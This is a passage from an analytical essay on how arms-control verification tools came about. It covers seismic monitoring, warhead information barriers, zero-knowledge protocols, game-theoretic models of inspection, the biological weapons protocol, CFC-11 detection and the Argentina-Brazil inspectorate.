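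It is harder to say how much of this comes from cooperation. Better computers and digital seismometers would have improved any network, and the prototype center near Washington grew out of the computer center that ARPA had funded to monitor Soviet tests. But putting stations inside Russia and giving every treaty member the same data required cooperation.

Joint development was slow. Twenty years passed between the group's first meeting and the treaty. By contrast, the American worldwide network recorded a Soviet explosion two years after Project Vela began. Much of the delay was political, since the main powers did not negotiate on a complete test ban for most of the 1980s, and the group could hardly finish a system for a treaty that was not being drafted. Still, a government that needed answers in 1961 could not have waited for the group.

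### When the measurement is itself the secret

Seismic data suit joint work because nobody needs to hide them. Simmons could let every party read all the data. That isn't possible with a nuclear warhead, because a detailed measurement of one may reveal its design. The inspector needs to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead without seeing the detailed measurements.

An information barrier is the usual answer. A detector measures the object, a computer checks the result against a rule both sides have agreed on, and the inspector sees only yes or no. Some barriers simply use a coarse sensor, like the low-resolution X-rays used under the INF Treaty.

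The rule can take two forms. An attribute system checks whether certain properties, such as the proportion of one isotope, fall within an agreed range. Mayhew and colleagues point out that a narrow range may reveal secrets, while a wide one makes it easier to fool the system with another radioactive material. A template system compares the object with a reference warhead and reports only whether they match. It needs no agreed range, but somebody has to confirm that the reference warhead is genuine, perhaps by picking it at random from a declared stockpile.

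The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on an attribute system in the Trilateral Initiative from 1996 to 2002. Thomas Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the aim was to let the two countries place material from weapons under permanent international monitoring, even while its form was still classified. The agency's ordinary safeguards had not been designed for classified material.

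Experts from all three parties met for years and drew up joint requirements for an instrument called AVNG, which would measure both gamma rays and neutrons. Gamma rays reveal the presence of plutonium and the proportions of its isotopes. Neutrons give an estimate of the mass, because plutonium-240 splits spontaneously and releases neutrons in bursts, and a detector can count how often several arrive together. The instrument would combine these readings behind the barrier and show whether the object passed. The designers also had to find a way to calibrate it with unclassified samples that might be quite unlike the real objects.

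The initiative ended before anyone used the system on a real stockpile. Shea recalls that after elections in both countries, the new administrations decided to "end the effort, call it a success, and walk away". Technical work continued, and in 2009 Russian weapons scientists at Sarov demonstrated a prototype they had built with American support. The project also produced a model legal agreement, which Shea and Rockwood think could still be the basis for new arrangements (*Nuclear Disarmament*).

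Technical problems stood in the way as well as politics. Mayhew and colleagues list authentication of the equipment among the open questions, and the parties had worked out approaches only for plutonium, leaving uranium aside. Joint development is supposed to deliver authentication, but six years of it had not done so.

### What Britain and Norway built

Britain and Norway began working on a simpler barrier in 2007. They agreed on one design and each built a prototype (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010). The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's warheads, built the British one, and the Institute for Energy Technology and the Defence Research Establishment built the Norwegian one.

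In both prototypes, a germanium detector recorded gamma rays, and an electronic unit compared their energies with those of the declared material. A green light meant the material was present, and a red light meant it was missing or there was too little of it. The unit then deleted the data. The partners considered joint design essential because the inspector would see only a colored light. They used ordinary commercial parts in replaceable modules, so inspectors could ask the host to swap out a module and then examine it. Even after a measurement, inspectors could receive every module except the one that had processed the secret data.

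The two countries tested the prototypes in Norway in June 2009, during an exercise based on an imaginary treaty. They swapped roles, so Norway played a nuclear power dismantling a bomb and Britain played the non-nuclear inspector. A cobalt-60 source stood in for the plutonium. The inspectors used the barrier four times, and each time it correctly confirmed the source.

Other parts of the inspection went less smoothly. The inspectors sealed the rooms with tags containing randomly scattered glitter, which they photographed so that nobody could swap the tags unnoticed. Some seals peeled off painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal properly. At times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts and could have taken measurements unsupervised. Everyone assumed that the equipment had already been authenticated and certified, so the exercise did not test the main reason for building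 it jointly.

None of the measurements could prove that the original object was the declared bomb either, which specialists call the initialization problem. Inspectors might follow a container perfectly from room to room without knowing whether it had held a real weapon at the start.

Norway played the inspector in an exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by the two governments, reports that the inspectors left without a complete picture of the facility. The hosts would not describe how the containers were made, so the inspectors couldn't judge how well their own seals and detector would work, or rule out deception. These problems arose even though the two governments were allies and both wanted the exercise to succeed. The United States and Britain had similar trouble in 2010 and 2011, when, according to the Federation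 of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, confusion and friction soon arose between the people playing host and monitor.

The partners improved the instrument over time. In 2012 they tested it on plutonium samples of hundreds of grams at Dounreay, in Scotland, with European nuclear inspectors present. It checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeded an agreed threshold. They changed the analysis to improve its accuracy and tested the instrument again on standard samples in 2014. They also wrote the software in both a high-level language and assembly code, which is closer to machine instructions, to find out which version was easier to authenticate. They still described the device as a research tool and expected difficulties using it at a real weapons site.

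### Comparing two warheads without measuring either

Alexander Glaser, a Princeton physicist, wanted to avoid giving a computer the secret at all. A computer scientist told him that the problem resembled a zero-knowledge proof, a way of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, argues that information barriers make inspection systems more complicated and harder to authenticate and certify.

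One method for verifying warheads compares a warhead with a reference warhead. A beam of neutrons passes through each object into an array of small detectors, which contain droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them. Counting the bubbles would normally produce a picture like an X-ray. To prevent that, the host secretly puts bubbles into the detectors beforehand, in a pattern that is the negative of the picture.

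Suppose every detector should end up with 5,000 bubbles, the figure in the team's simulations. Behind a dense part of the warhead, the beam might add 1,200 bubbles, so the host preloads 3,800. Behind a thinner part it might add 3,000, so the host preloads 2,000. After the exposure every detector shows about 5,000, apart from random variation of around 70. The inspector sees a blank picture and learns nothing about the design. If someone has removed material from the test object, some detectors show too many or too few bubbles.

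A dishonest host could prepare a different negative for a fake warhead, so that the fake also produced a blank picture. To prevent this, the host must prepare the arrays in advance, and the inspector then chooses at random which array goes behind which object. A host that has made different negatives for the real and fake warheads has an even chance of being caught in each round. Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five. A cheating host would have a 1 in 32 chance of guessing right five times in a row.

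*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) reported calculations in which the method distinguished well between complete objects and ones with missing material. In a physical experiment published in 2016, Sébastien Philippe, Glaser, Goldston and Francesco d'Errico used arrangements of steel and aluminum cubes instead of warheads. The detectors could tell matching arrangements from different ones without revealing the pattern. The experiment showed that the physics works, but not that the method would work on a warhead in a guarded building. The inspector also still needs a reference warhead known to be real.

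The method assumes complete distrust, but no enemy's cheating prompted it. Researchers at Princeton and Microsoft developed it in the open, partly with money from American government agencies. This suggests that adversarial design can succeed without a rival. It doesn't fully support joint development either, because the inventors didn't need a Russian partner.

A partner would matter more when using the system. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, an American Physical Society article, includes the argument that both sides should develop the equipment together, so that each already understands the system when it is finished. Mayhew and colleagues worry that the method's complexity and unfamiliarity could put negotiators off.

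### Does working together help the cheat?

Joint design has a drawback that its supporters need to address. A host that helps build an instrument learns exactly how it works and could use that knowledge to get around it. Spy agencies keep their satellites' capabilities secret for the same reason.

Sharing a design is less risky for cryptographic signatures than for physical equipment. Cryptographers design signature systems to stay secure even if an opponent knows everything except the key, and Anderson argues that public review of such designs has done more good than harm. But a secret key cannot stop a seal from peeling off a wall, and Norway and the United Kingdom warned in 2010 that a host could use the resources of a whole state to exploit any weakness in the seals over time.

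As of April 2026, no treaty had used any of these systems to verify warheads, according to Mayhew and colleagues, and this counts against the joint view. It doesn't quite show that the instruments failed, since past treaties limited missiles, bombers and launchers and mostly counted warheads by indirect rules. But the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces has expired without a replacement, so there is no agreement in which to try them. In 2024 the United Nations General Assembly started the process of setting up a new group of scientific and technical experts, this time on verifying nuclear disarmament, which Mayhew and colleagues expect to begin work in 2027.

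## The case that neither matters most: what access reveals, and who decides what is enough

No treaty has yet used the jointly built warhead detectors, and spy satellites built by rivals flew for almost twelve years before a treaty relied on them. The tools' origins did not determine when they would become useful. According to the third view, it matters more whether a state can show that it is complying without revealing its secrets, and who decides how much proof is enough.

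Coe and Vaynman ask why so few states in an arms race let their rivals inspect them, even though doing so can remove the fear of secret cheating. That fear is the usual explanation for why rivals rarely agree to stop racing, although stopping would save both sides money.

### One state that might arm and one that watches

Their model has two states in a long dispute, one that might build a new weapon and one that watches it. In each round the watcher either takes a costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms buildup, or offers a settlement. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to invest in the weapon. The watcher sometimes misses an investment but never gets a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman expect a few false alarms to make little difference, though frequent ones would make deals harder because an honest state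 might be punished anyway.

Without a deal, the arming state invests in its weapon program and keeps inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman explain in their appendix that it excludes inspectors because they would learn things that could help the watcher in a conflict. It isn't trying to hide the program, which the watcher already expects.

A deal works by reward. The arming state stops investing, the watcher offers better settlements in return, and the better settlements end if the watcher detects cheating. Such a deal can hold without any inspections if

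δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W−V)

The values in this table are illustrative and do not describe any real dispute.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | What a payoff next round is worth compared with the same payoff now | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one round of investment produces the weapon | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that the watcher detects a round of investment that failed to produce it | to be found |
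| S | What the two sides together gain from having a deal | 1 or 0.3 |
| k | Cost of one round of investment | 0.05 |
| W | What the arming state can expect once it has the weapon | W−V = 3 |
| V | What it can expect if the watcher catches and punishes it | |

The right side is the temptation to cheat, here −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 3, or 0.22. The left side is the expected penalty. The cheater loses S, the largest reward the watcher can offer, if the investment succeeds and everyone sees the weapon, or if it fails and the watcher notices.

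If S is 1, the penalty outweighs the temptation once τ reaches about 0.16. If S is only 0.3, τ has to reach about 0.79. So the same sensor could be good enough for a deal that saves both sides a lot but far too weak for one that saves them little.

The detection chance of 0.16 applies to every round. A cheater in this example needs ten rounds on average to get the weapon, so the watcher would catch it before it finished about 59 percent of the time. If the cheater's chance of success in each round doubles to 0.2 and S stays at 1, the detection chance needed rises from 0.16 to 0.43. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect a nuclear ban to need closer monitoring in a country with advanced nuclear technology. They also expect a limit of a hundred warheads to need less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden warheads would change the balance of power less.

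### How a sharper sensor can spoil a deal

When a state cannot see enough from outside to verify a deal, the other side has to allow monitoring. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum level of monitoring the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, the security requirement, because the monitoring state might learn so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

Extending the example shows both. The disputed issues are worth 1 in each round, or 10 over the whole future at δ = 0.9. Suppose a conflict would give the arming state nothing, and would give the watcher 9 without inspections and more with them.

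| | No inspections | Coarse sensor | Sharp sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection chance achieved | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Watcher's value from a conflict | 9.0 | 9.2 | 9.8 |
| Gain from a deal (S) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Detection chance needed | 0.16 | 0.23 | none is enough |
| Is a deal possible? | No | Yes | No |

The sharp sensor detects three times as much cheating as the coarse one, but it prepares the watcher so well for a conflict that the watcher has little to gain from a deal.

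It also breaks the security requirement that the amounts each side could get by abandoning the deal add up to no more than the 10 available. The watcher could use its access for a round and then start a conflict, which is worth 0.9 × 9.8, or 8.82. The host could throw the inspectors out and start arming, which is worth 1.22, including the current round's settlement. These amounts add up to 10.04, so no settlement would keep both sides in the deal. With the coarse sensor the total is 9.50, which is within the limit.

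A sharper sensor does no harm if it reveals nothing else of military use. Coe and Vaynman show that a deal is always possible in that case, however tempting it is to cheat. The result depends on their assumption that rounds are short, so a cheater can't get far before the watcher responds.

How much a sensor reveals depends largely on what is near the thing it measures. Plants that make nuclear explosive material are large and few, but a state could turn the material into bombs at many military bases, where inspectors would also see much that is unrelated to the bombs. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain why the nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives.

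### Warships, aircraft and missiles

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships through treaties signed in Washington and London that included no inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. A navy might have hidden a little extra tonnage, but the British Admiralty considered that marginal.

Talks on armies and air forces failed. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so the limits would have needed inspectors like those the Allies had sent to Germany after the First World War. Britain feared inspectors would discover that its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned this, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. Inspections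 could therefore threaten a state's security even when the inspector was a friendly country.

The Cold War evidence is similar. A 1951 CIA report warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded a few years later. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better reconnaissance satellites.

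Satellites alone could not verify the INF Treaty, because the missiles it banned sat on mobile launchers that could move at night. In the talks of 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. After 1985 it proposed access to only one production plant. Soviet leaders also changed their minds about the danger of inspection, though no new instrument prompted this. They decided that their generals had resisted inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power.

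These cases fit the model well, but much of the evidence is what officials said about the risks of inspection. The Soviet generals show why such statements are hard to rely on. An official who opposes a treaty for other reasons can always say that inspectors would see too much, and the negotiating records may not show whether that claim was true.

### Silos and fermenters

Vaynman and Volpe examine why some technologies are much harder to inspect safely than others. They consider how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses look alike, and a close look reveals more unrelated information when the technology is widely used.

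Missile silos are easy to tell apart from civilian launch sites. In the early 1960s, the Soviet space program and missile force used the same rockets and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in hardened underground silos, which satellite launches don't need, while space rockets still took off from well-known launch centers. Counting silos also reveals little about the rest of the army or the economy, because long-range rockets have only a few uses.

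A fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, can make a vaccine or a biological weapon, and it looks the same from outside either way. An inspector would have to study its contents and records, and could leave with a drug company's trade secrets. States banned biological weapons in 1972 but set up no system for checking compliance.

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time, making 29 cases:

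| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases, such as long-range missiles since 1970; technology is little obstacle to a deal | 16 cases, such as warships; states rely on spying or tightly restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, such as nuclear material; deals are possible with intrusive inspections | 5 cases, such as biotechnology since 1953 and cyber weapons; almost no deals |

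Nuclear material shows why the two properties should be kept separate. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors need a lot of access. But nuclear plants are mostly isolated from other industries and military forces. In 1967 West German officials feared that inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they raised no security concerns about anything outside their civil nuclear program.

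This work also complicates the explanation of SALT I. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the change after 1964 partly to the missiles, which had become easier to tell from space rockets regardless of how good the satellites were. The missiles changed and the satellites improved in the same few years, so a single pair of negotiations can't show which mattered more. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, a monitoring tool can become more useful because its target has changed.

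### Adequate, effective and foolproof

In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a complete ban on antisatellite weapons without inspections that might expose American secrets. Vaynman and Volpe treat this as a case where technology blocked a deal. But Gallagher (2019), in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, writes that the same administration thought banning antisatellite attacks would be a foolhardy restriction on American freedom to develop and use advanced weapons. The administration might have rejected the ban even if it had been easy to verify.

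Nancy Gallagher, who studies arms control at the University of Maryland, argues that no technical fact can settle how much verification is enough. The answer depends on beliefs about the other side's intentions and about the value of a small military advantage, and people hold those beliefs partly for ideological reasons. At best, politics settles the question for a while, when one set of beliefs prevails or groups with different beliefs happen to want the same treaty.

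The American standard for verification changed twice during the Cold War. In the first nuclear decade, opponents of agreements demanded "foolproof" verification. In the 1960s, Thomas Schelling and other strategists around Harvard and MIT argued that verification was "adequate" if it could deter or detect a militarily significant violation in time to prevent harm. Reagan's officials wanted "effective" verification, which in practice was a much stricter standard.

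The definitions of "adequate" and "effective" are almost the same. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* quotes Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms negotiators, who also defined his standard as detecting any militarily significant violation in time to respond. Their supporters disagreed over what counted as significant. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, linked "adequate" to the doctrine that small changes matter little when both sides already have huge arsenals, and "effective" to the belief that even a slight superiority is worth having. Secretary of State James Baker later widened the test to include patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk.

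In the model, this is a dispute over W−V, the value of cheating successfully. If one official puts it at 3 and a more hawkish one puts it at 5, with S still at 1, the first needs a detection chance of 0.16 and the second needs 0.38. A sensor that catches a quarter of violations each round would satisfy only the first official, even if both agreed on how well it worked. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) starts from the common view that an arms control agreement is only as strong as the ability to verify it. By Gallagher's account, a government could measure that strength and still not know whether to sign. *Lessons from the Unhappy History of Verification in North Korea* (2018), an article on the website *38 North*, calls verification "a political judgment in a technical guise".

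Some people who demand strict verification don't want an agreement at all. According to Gallagher, some of Reagan's officials insisted on inspections because they were confident that Moscow would never accept them, though in 1987 it did. In 1999 senators debated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty largely in technical terms, but some Republicans who opposed it would have supported it if a Republican president had negotiated it. Van der Vink and Paine write that opponents of a test ban in the 1980s presented uncertainty in seismic monitoring as a fatal flaw, when the main obstacle was that several administrations would not face the question of whether to stop developing new warheads.

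Coe and Vaynman disagree with Gallagher about the cause. They argue that domestic politics is difficult only because inspections reveal so much that each side refuses the monitoring that would satisfy the other side's hawks. That plausibly explains hawks who fear cheating, but not officials who want to keep building weapons. The seismic record favors Gallagher. American monitoring met Washington's own standard for a complete test ban by the late 1960s, yet the United States kept testing until 1992. Still, governments can only choose among the checks that exist, and satellites can't identify what is growing in a fermenter, however lenient a government's standard is.

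### When adversaries sign at all

A government also has to want a deal before any of this matters. Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that today's great powers mostly don't, because their leaders haven't seen the consequences of going without one as serious enough. But Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that whether an agreement on AI is politically feasible can also depend on whether states can verify it.

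Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* offers an explanation of when adversaries sign agreements. A state won't sign anything if it is sure its adversary will cheat, and it doesn't need a formal agreement if it is sure the adversary will behave well, since informal restraint is easier. Agreements become more likely when states are least certain, and Vaynman argues that domestic political upheaval is one of the main causes of this uncertainty. A new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest makes foreign observers doubt what they used to believe, even if they can't tell whether things have become better or worse.

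The kind of verification states use depends on their earlier relationship. Former enemies risk cooperating only with intrusive monitoring. Friendlier states hedge by putting informal arrangements in writing and adding light checks, such as exchanges of information.

Vaynman's opening example of states taking a risk is the INF Treaty. On September 10, 1987, Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room to settle what verification the treaty should require, and argued over whether the Soviet Union's new leaders meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to work out what the Iran-Contra scandal and Reagan's falling popularity meant. The two governments signed the treaty three months later. Vaynman thinks the doubts on both sides probably helped, though she admits that precise accounts of the Soviet leaders' thinking are scarce.

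### What rivalry and joint design can still change

Supporters of the rivalry view can accept the whole model and still claim that rivalry matters a great deal, because rivals paid for much of the remote sensing technology. A satellite raises the chance of detection without inspectors, so the host risks no extra secrets by signing. Coe and Vaynman themselves say that spy satellites were key to some Cold War deals, and they suspect that better remote sensing explains why most arms control agreements date from the second half of the twentieth century.

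This reply is strongest for large objects that stay outdoors, like battleships and silos. It did not hold for mobile missiles, and it would hold even less for fermenters. States that rely on remote tools tend to limit the weapons those tools can see, which may not be the most dangerous ones.

In the example, the sharp sensor failed because it made a conflict worth 9.8 to the watcher. Supporters of joint development answer that if the two sides could design a device with the same detection chance that revealed almost nothing else, that value would stay near 9 and a deal would be possible. Britain and Norway built information barriers to limit what is revealed. Coe and Vaynman suggest another option, a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying, but the host has to trust that its enemies won't infiltrate the inspectors, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq.

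One side can also make a sensor less revealing without joint design, as long as the other can satisfy itself that the restriction is real. According to Coe and Vaynman, for example, the United States devised the INF Treaty's deliberately limited missile sensor. The model does not include the step of checking the restriction, because both states in it already know exactly how much an inspection would reveal. Real hosts have to find out, and one way is to test the device with the other side.

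## Would the tools have been built without a rival?

If rivalry produces good verification technology, the tools should appear where governments fear each other most and be scarce where they have little to fear. Biological weapons don't easily fit the first half of that prediction, and a banned gas used in insulating foam doesn't easily fit the second.

### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) explains that its members had to police one another because it had no inspectors. A government that suspected a violation could ask for consultations or go to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

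In 1973 the Soviet government founded Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that worked on biological weapons. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) describes how the secret came out. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a weapons factory at Sverdlovsk, and by the mid-1980s the United States and Britain had extensive intelligence pointing to an illegal program. Their leaders raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a research director at Biopreparat, defected to Britain in late 1989.

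Kelly, a British microbiologist, took part in all the inspections that followed. In January 1991 a British-American team visited four institutes that Pasechnik had known well. Long negotiations over the terms had given the hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted they were working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said some milling machines were for grinding salt.

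In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States signed an agreement that allowed visits to non-military biological sites at 24 hours' notice. A minister's answer to the UK Parliament lists visits to four Russian facilities, in October 1993 and January 1994. At three of the four, there were disputes about where the site ended. Two of them shared their grounds with other suspect organizations, and Russia would open the neighboring buildings only if the visitors gave up a different site. At three of the facilities the visitors still saw signs of weapons work since 1975, such as large-scale production in hardened buildings and space for weapon-filling lines.

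They never got into the military laboratories, and they found no single piece of conclusive proof. The talks petered out, and in April 1996 a letter from Russia's foreign minister to his American counterpart went unanswered.

Unlike the seismologists of the 1960s, the inspectors had access to the other side's territory. But every Russian site they visited could serve peaceful or military purposes, so they had to judge what they saw against what defectors had told them. Kelly thought in 2002 that no existing inspection procedure could establish whether Russia had given up biological weapons for good.

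### Why the verification protocol collapsed

In 1991 the United States blocked formal talks on adding verification to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that no international system could verify compliance. The Clinton administration had the same doubts but thought that more openness might deter violations, and negotiations on a protocol began in 1995. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, had produced a 218-page compromise. Pearson, Dando and Sims report in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* that more than 50 of the roughly 55 governments taking part wanted to use it as the basis for a final agreement.

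On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text and said that no changes could fix it. His main reason, according to *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001), was the number of places to inspect. The ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of recognizable plants, which inspectors can visit regularly. But almost any biological facility of some size could be turned to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands. Inspectors could therefore visit only a sample of the sites that governments had declared, and the declared sites would themselves be a nearly random selection of the relevant ones.

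Mahley said the United States had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. But they would endanger company secrets and American work on defenses against germ weapons. A competitor could work out the size of a company's market even from the capacity of its plant.

When Russian inspectors asked to visit two of the drug company Pfizer's American sites in 1994, the company was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene. Kelly counts the reaction of Pfizer and its trade association among the causes of the American rejection in 2001.

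Ward argues that the talks would have failed anyway. Russia wanted laboratories to count as innocent if they held less than set quantities of germs. It first proposed that only the Security Council could authorize investigations, and later proposed excluding evidence from defectors, who had done more than anyone to expose the Soviet program. Iran and several other countries wanted the protocol to dismantle Western export controls.

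The Arms Control Association, an American group that supports such treaties, put more weight on the administration's "demonstrated antipathy to arms treaties". Later events partly support this. That winter the United States was the only country that wanted to end the negotiating group's mandate, and Rissanen (2002) reports that by the following September it opposed even the follow-up meetings it had proposed. But dislike of treaties can't be the whole explanation, since two earlier administrations had also doubted that anyone could verify the ban.

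This case counts against the rivalry view because the fear was real and the tool still wasn't built. The same rivalry had led to funding for Project Vela's seismographs, but an underground explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometers away, while a fermenter gives off no comparable signal. Vaynman and Volpe class this kind of technology as both widespread and hard to tell apart from its civilian uses. A frightened government can fund a better detector only if there is something to detect. Russia's behavior in the talks also suggests that a rival with something to hide will take part in writing the inspection rules and try to weaken them. This drawback of rivalry is less clear in the seismic case.

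### The gas that should have been disappearing

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used to blow insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, required all countries to stop producing CFC-11 by 2010 because it destroys ozone. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006, though old foam continued to leak the gas.

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) measures CFC-11 at remote sites around the world. Chemical reactions in the upper atmosphere destroy a little under 2 percent of the gas each year, so its concentration would fall at about that rate if nobody released any more. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found that the concentration fell by about 0.85 percent a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 0.4 percent a year from mid-2015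 to mid-2017. Using a simple model of the atmosphere, they estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, from about 54,000.

A slower decline could also have meant that the atmosphere was destroying less of the gas. To separate the two explanations, the researchers compared the hemispheres. Air mixes slowly across the equator, so a gas builds up on the side where people release it. The excess in the Northern Hemisphere had grown by half. In more detailed models, changes in the winds could account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions.

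Measurements at Mauna Loa, an observatory in Hawaii, gave a clue to the location. In autumn, the observatory receives air from eastern Asia that carries industrial gases. After 2012, CFC-11 levels there began to rise and fall with those gases.

Leaking foam, the only innocent explanation left, would have required the share of stored gas escaping each year to double in fifteen years. Montzka and colleagues thought this improbable and concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it. They inferred this by elimination, as they had no direct observations of a factory making the gas.

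*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) narrowed the search with two stations much closer to the source, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. When a plume of CFC-11 arrived, the researchers used weather data to simulate where the air had come from. In Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, they say the increase came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, and amounted to about 7,000 tonnes a year between 2014 and 2017. That was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. The stations could not detect emissions from enough of the world to locate the rest.

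China carried out inspections in late 2018 and 2019 and announced stricter enforcement. Its inspectors found much less production than the atmospheric measurements implied, so in this case the distant instruments did better than the inspectors. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) found that global emissions then fell by 18,000 tonnes in a single year, to 52,000 tonnes in 2019, about the level before the increase. Eastern China accounted for roughly 60 percent of the drop from the 2014 to 2017 average, plus or minus 30 percentage points. In an announcement by CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, Montzka called the episode "a major test of the Montreal Protocol", which the treaty appeared to have passed.

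Scientists had measured CFC-11 regularly since the 1970s without a military adversary to prompt them, and their equipment was sensitive enough to catch a violation it had not been designed to catch. The monitoring network also avoided the transparency-security trade-off almost completely, because the gas drifts out of the emitting country on its own and carries no information about that country's army.

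It was an easy test in some respects. Nobody seems to have tried to fool the stations, and a determined government might have put the factories where coverage was poor. Detection was still slow, and more than five years passed between the start of the increase and its publication. The stations also measure only the gas that escapes, not the total that factories make. Most of the new gas probably went into foam, and Montzka and colleagues could only estimate that this had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the world's store. That range would be nearly useless to a military planner who needed to know the size of a hidden stockpile.

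### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil were serious rivals in the 1970s. Neither belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and each worried about what the other's nuclear program was for. They now have a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Dunlap notes in *ABACC to the future* that it is still the only agency of its kind run by two countries.

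Bandarra (2025), in *"A verification cotton" between crystals*, uses archives to trace proposals for nuclear inspections in Argentina and Brazil. Most of the proposals made while the rivalry was at its worst came from outsiders. In 1974 a West German diplomat suggested a regional inspectorate called SUDATOM, partly because his country was about to sell Brazil eight reactors. In 1977 an American congressman, Paul Findley, proposed that Argentina and Brazil inspect each other. Argentina's foreign ministry liked the plan, but Brazil dismissed it as the initiative of a private citizen. Brazil's president, Ernesto Geisel, had already written on a memorandum that nuclear cooperation would have to wait until the two countries settled other disputes, including one over a dam at Itaipu.

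Argentina and Brazil settled the dam dispute in 1979. Brazil quietly helped Argentina during the Falklands War of 1982, and both countries returned to civilian rule. In 1985 Argentina's new president, Raúl Alfonsín, proposed mutual inspections. The two presidents toured each other's formerly secret enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988, and their successors created ABACC in 1991.

The experts who drafted the common accounting system had expected each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's plants. The negotiators decided against this because any discrepancy would have become a direct accusation. They put an independent agency between the two countries, which a Brazilian safeguards expert compared to cotton packed between two crystals. The agency now carries out more than a hundred inspections a year at 75 facilities.

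Argentina and Brazil created their joint inspection agency when their fear of each other was already fading, which counts against a simple version of the rivalry view. The IAEA quotes its head, Rafael Grossi, as saying that the joint agency "helped end a potential disastrous nuclear arms race", but in Bandarra's chronology most of the rivalry had ended before the agency existed. Still, the two countries would hardly have needed it if they had never suspected each other. Alfonsín also wanted to reassure foreign governments about Argentina's program without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which both countries considered unfair. Foreign suspicion therefore provided some of the motivation that mutual suspicion had not.

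ABACC is also mainly an organizational achievement. Techniques for measuring nuclear material already existed, but its founders still needed a shared set of accounts and inspectors whom both sides would believe.

### Who makes the IAEA's instruments

Many of those techniques came from the IAEA's own inspections. The IAEA gets much of its technology through support programs that member governments pay for. Its staff draw up a research plan and list what the inspectors lack, and managers approve specific requests and send them to the programs. *Evolution of a safeguards support program* covers the past and future of the American program, POTAS.

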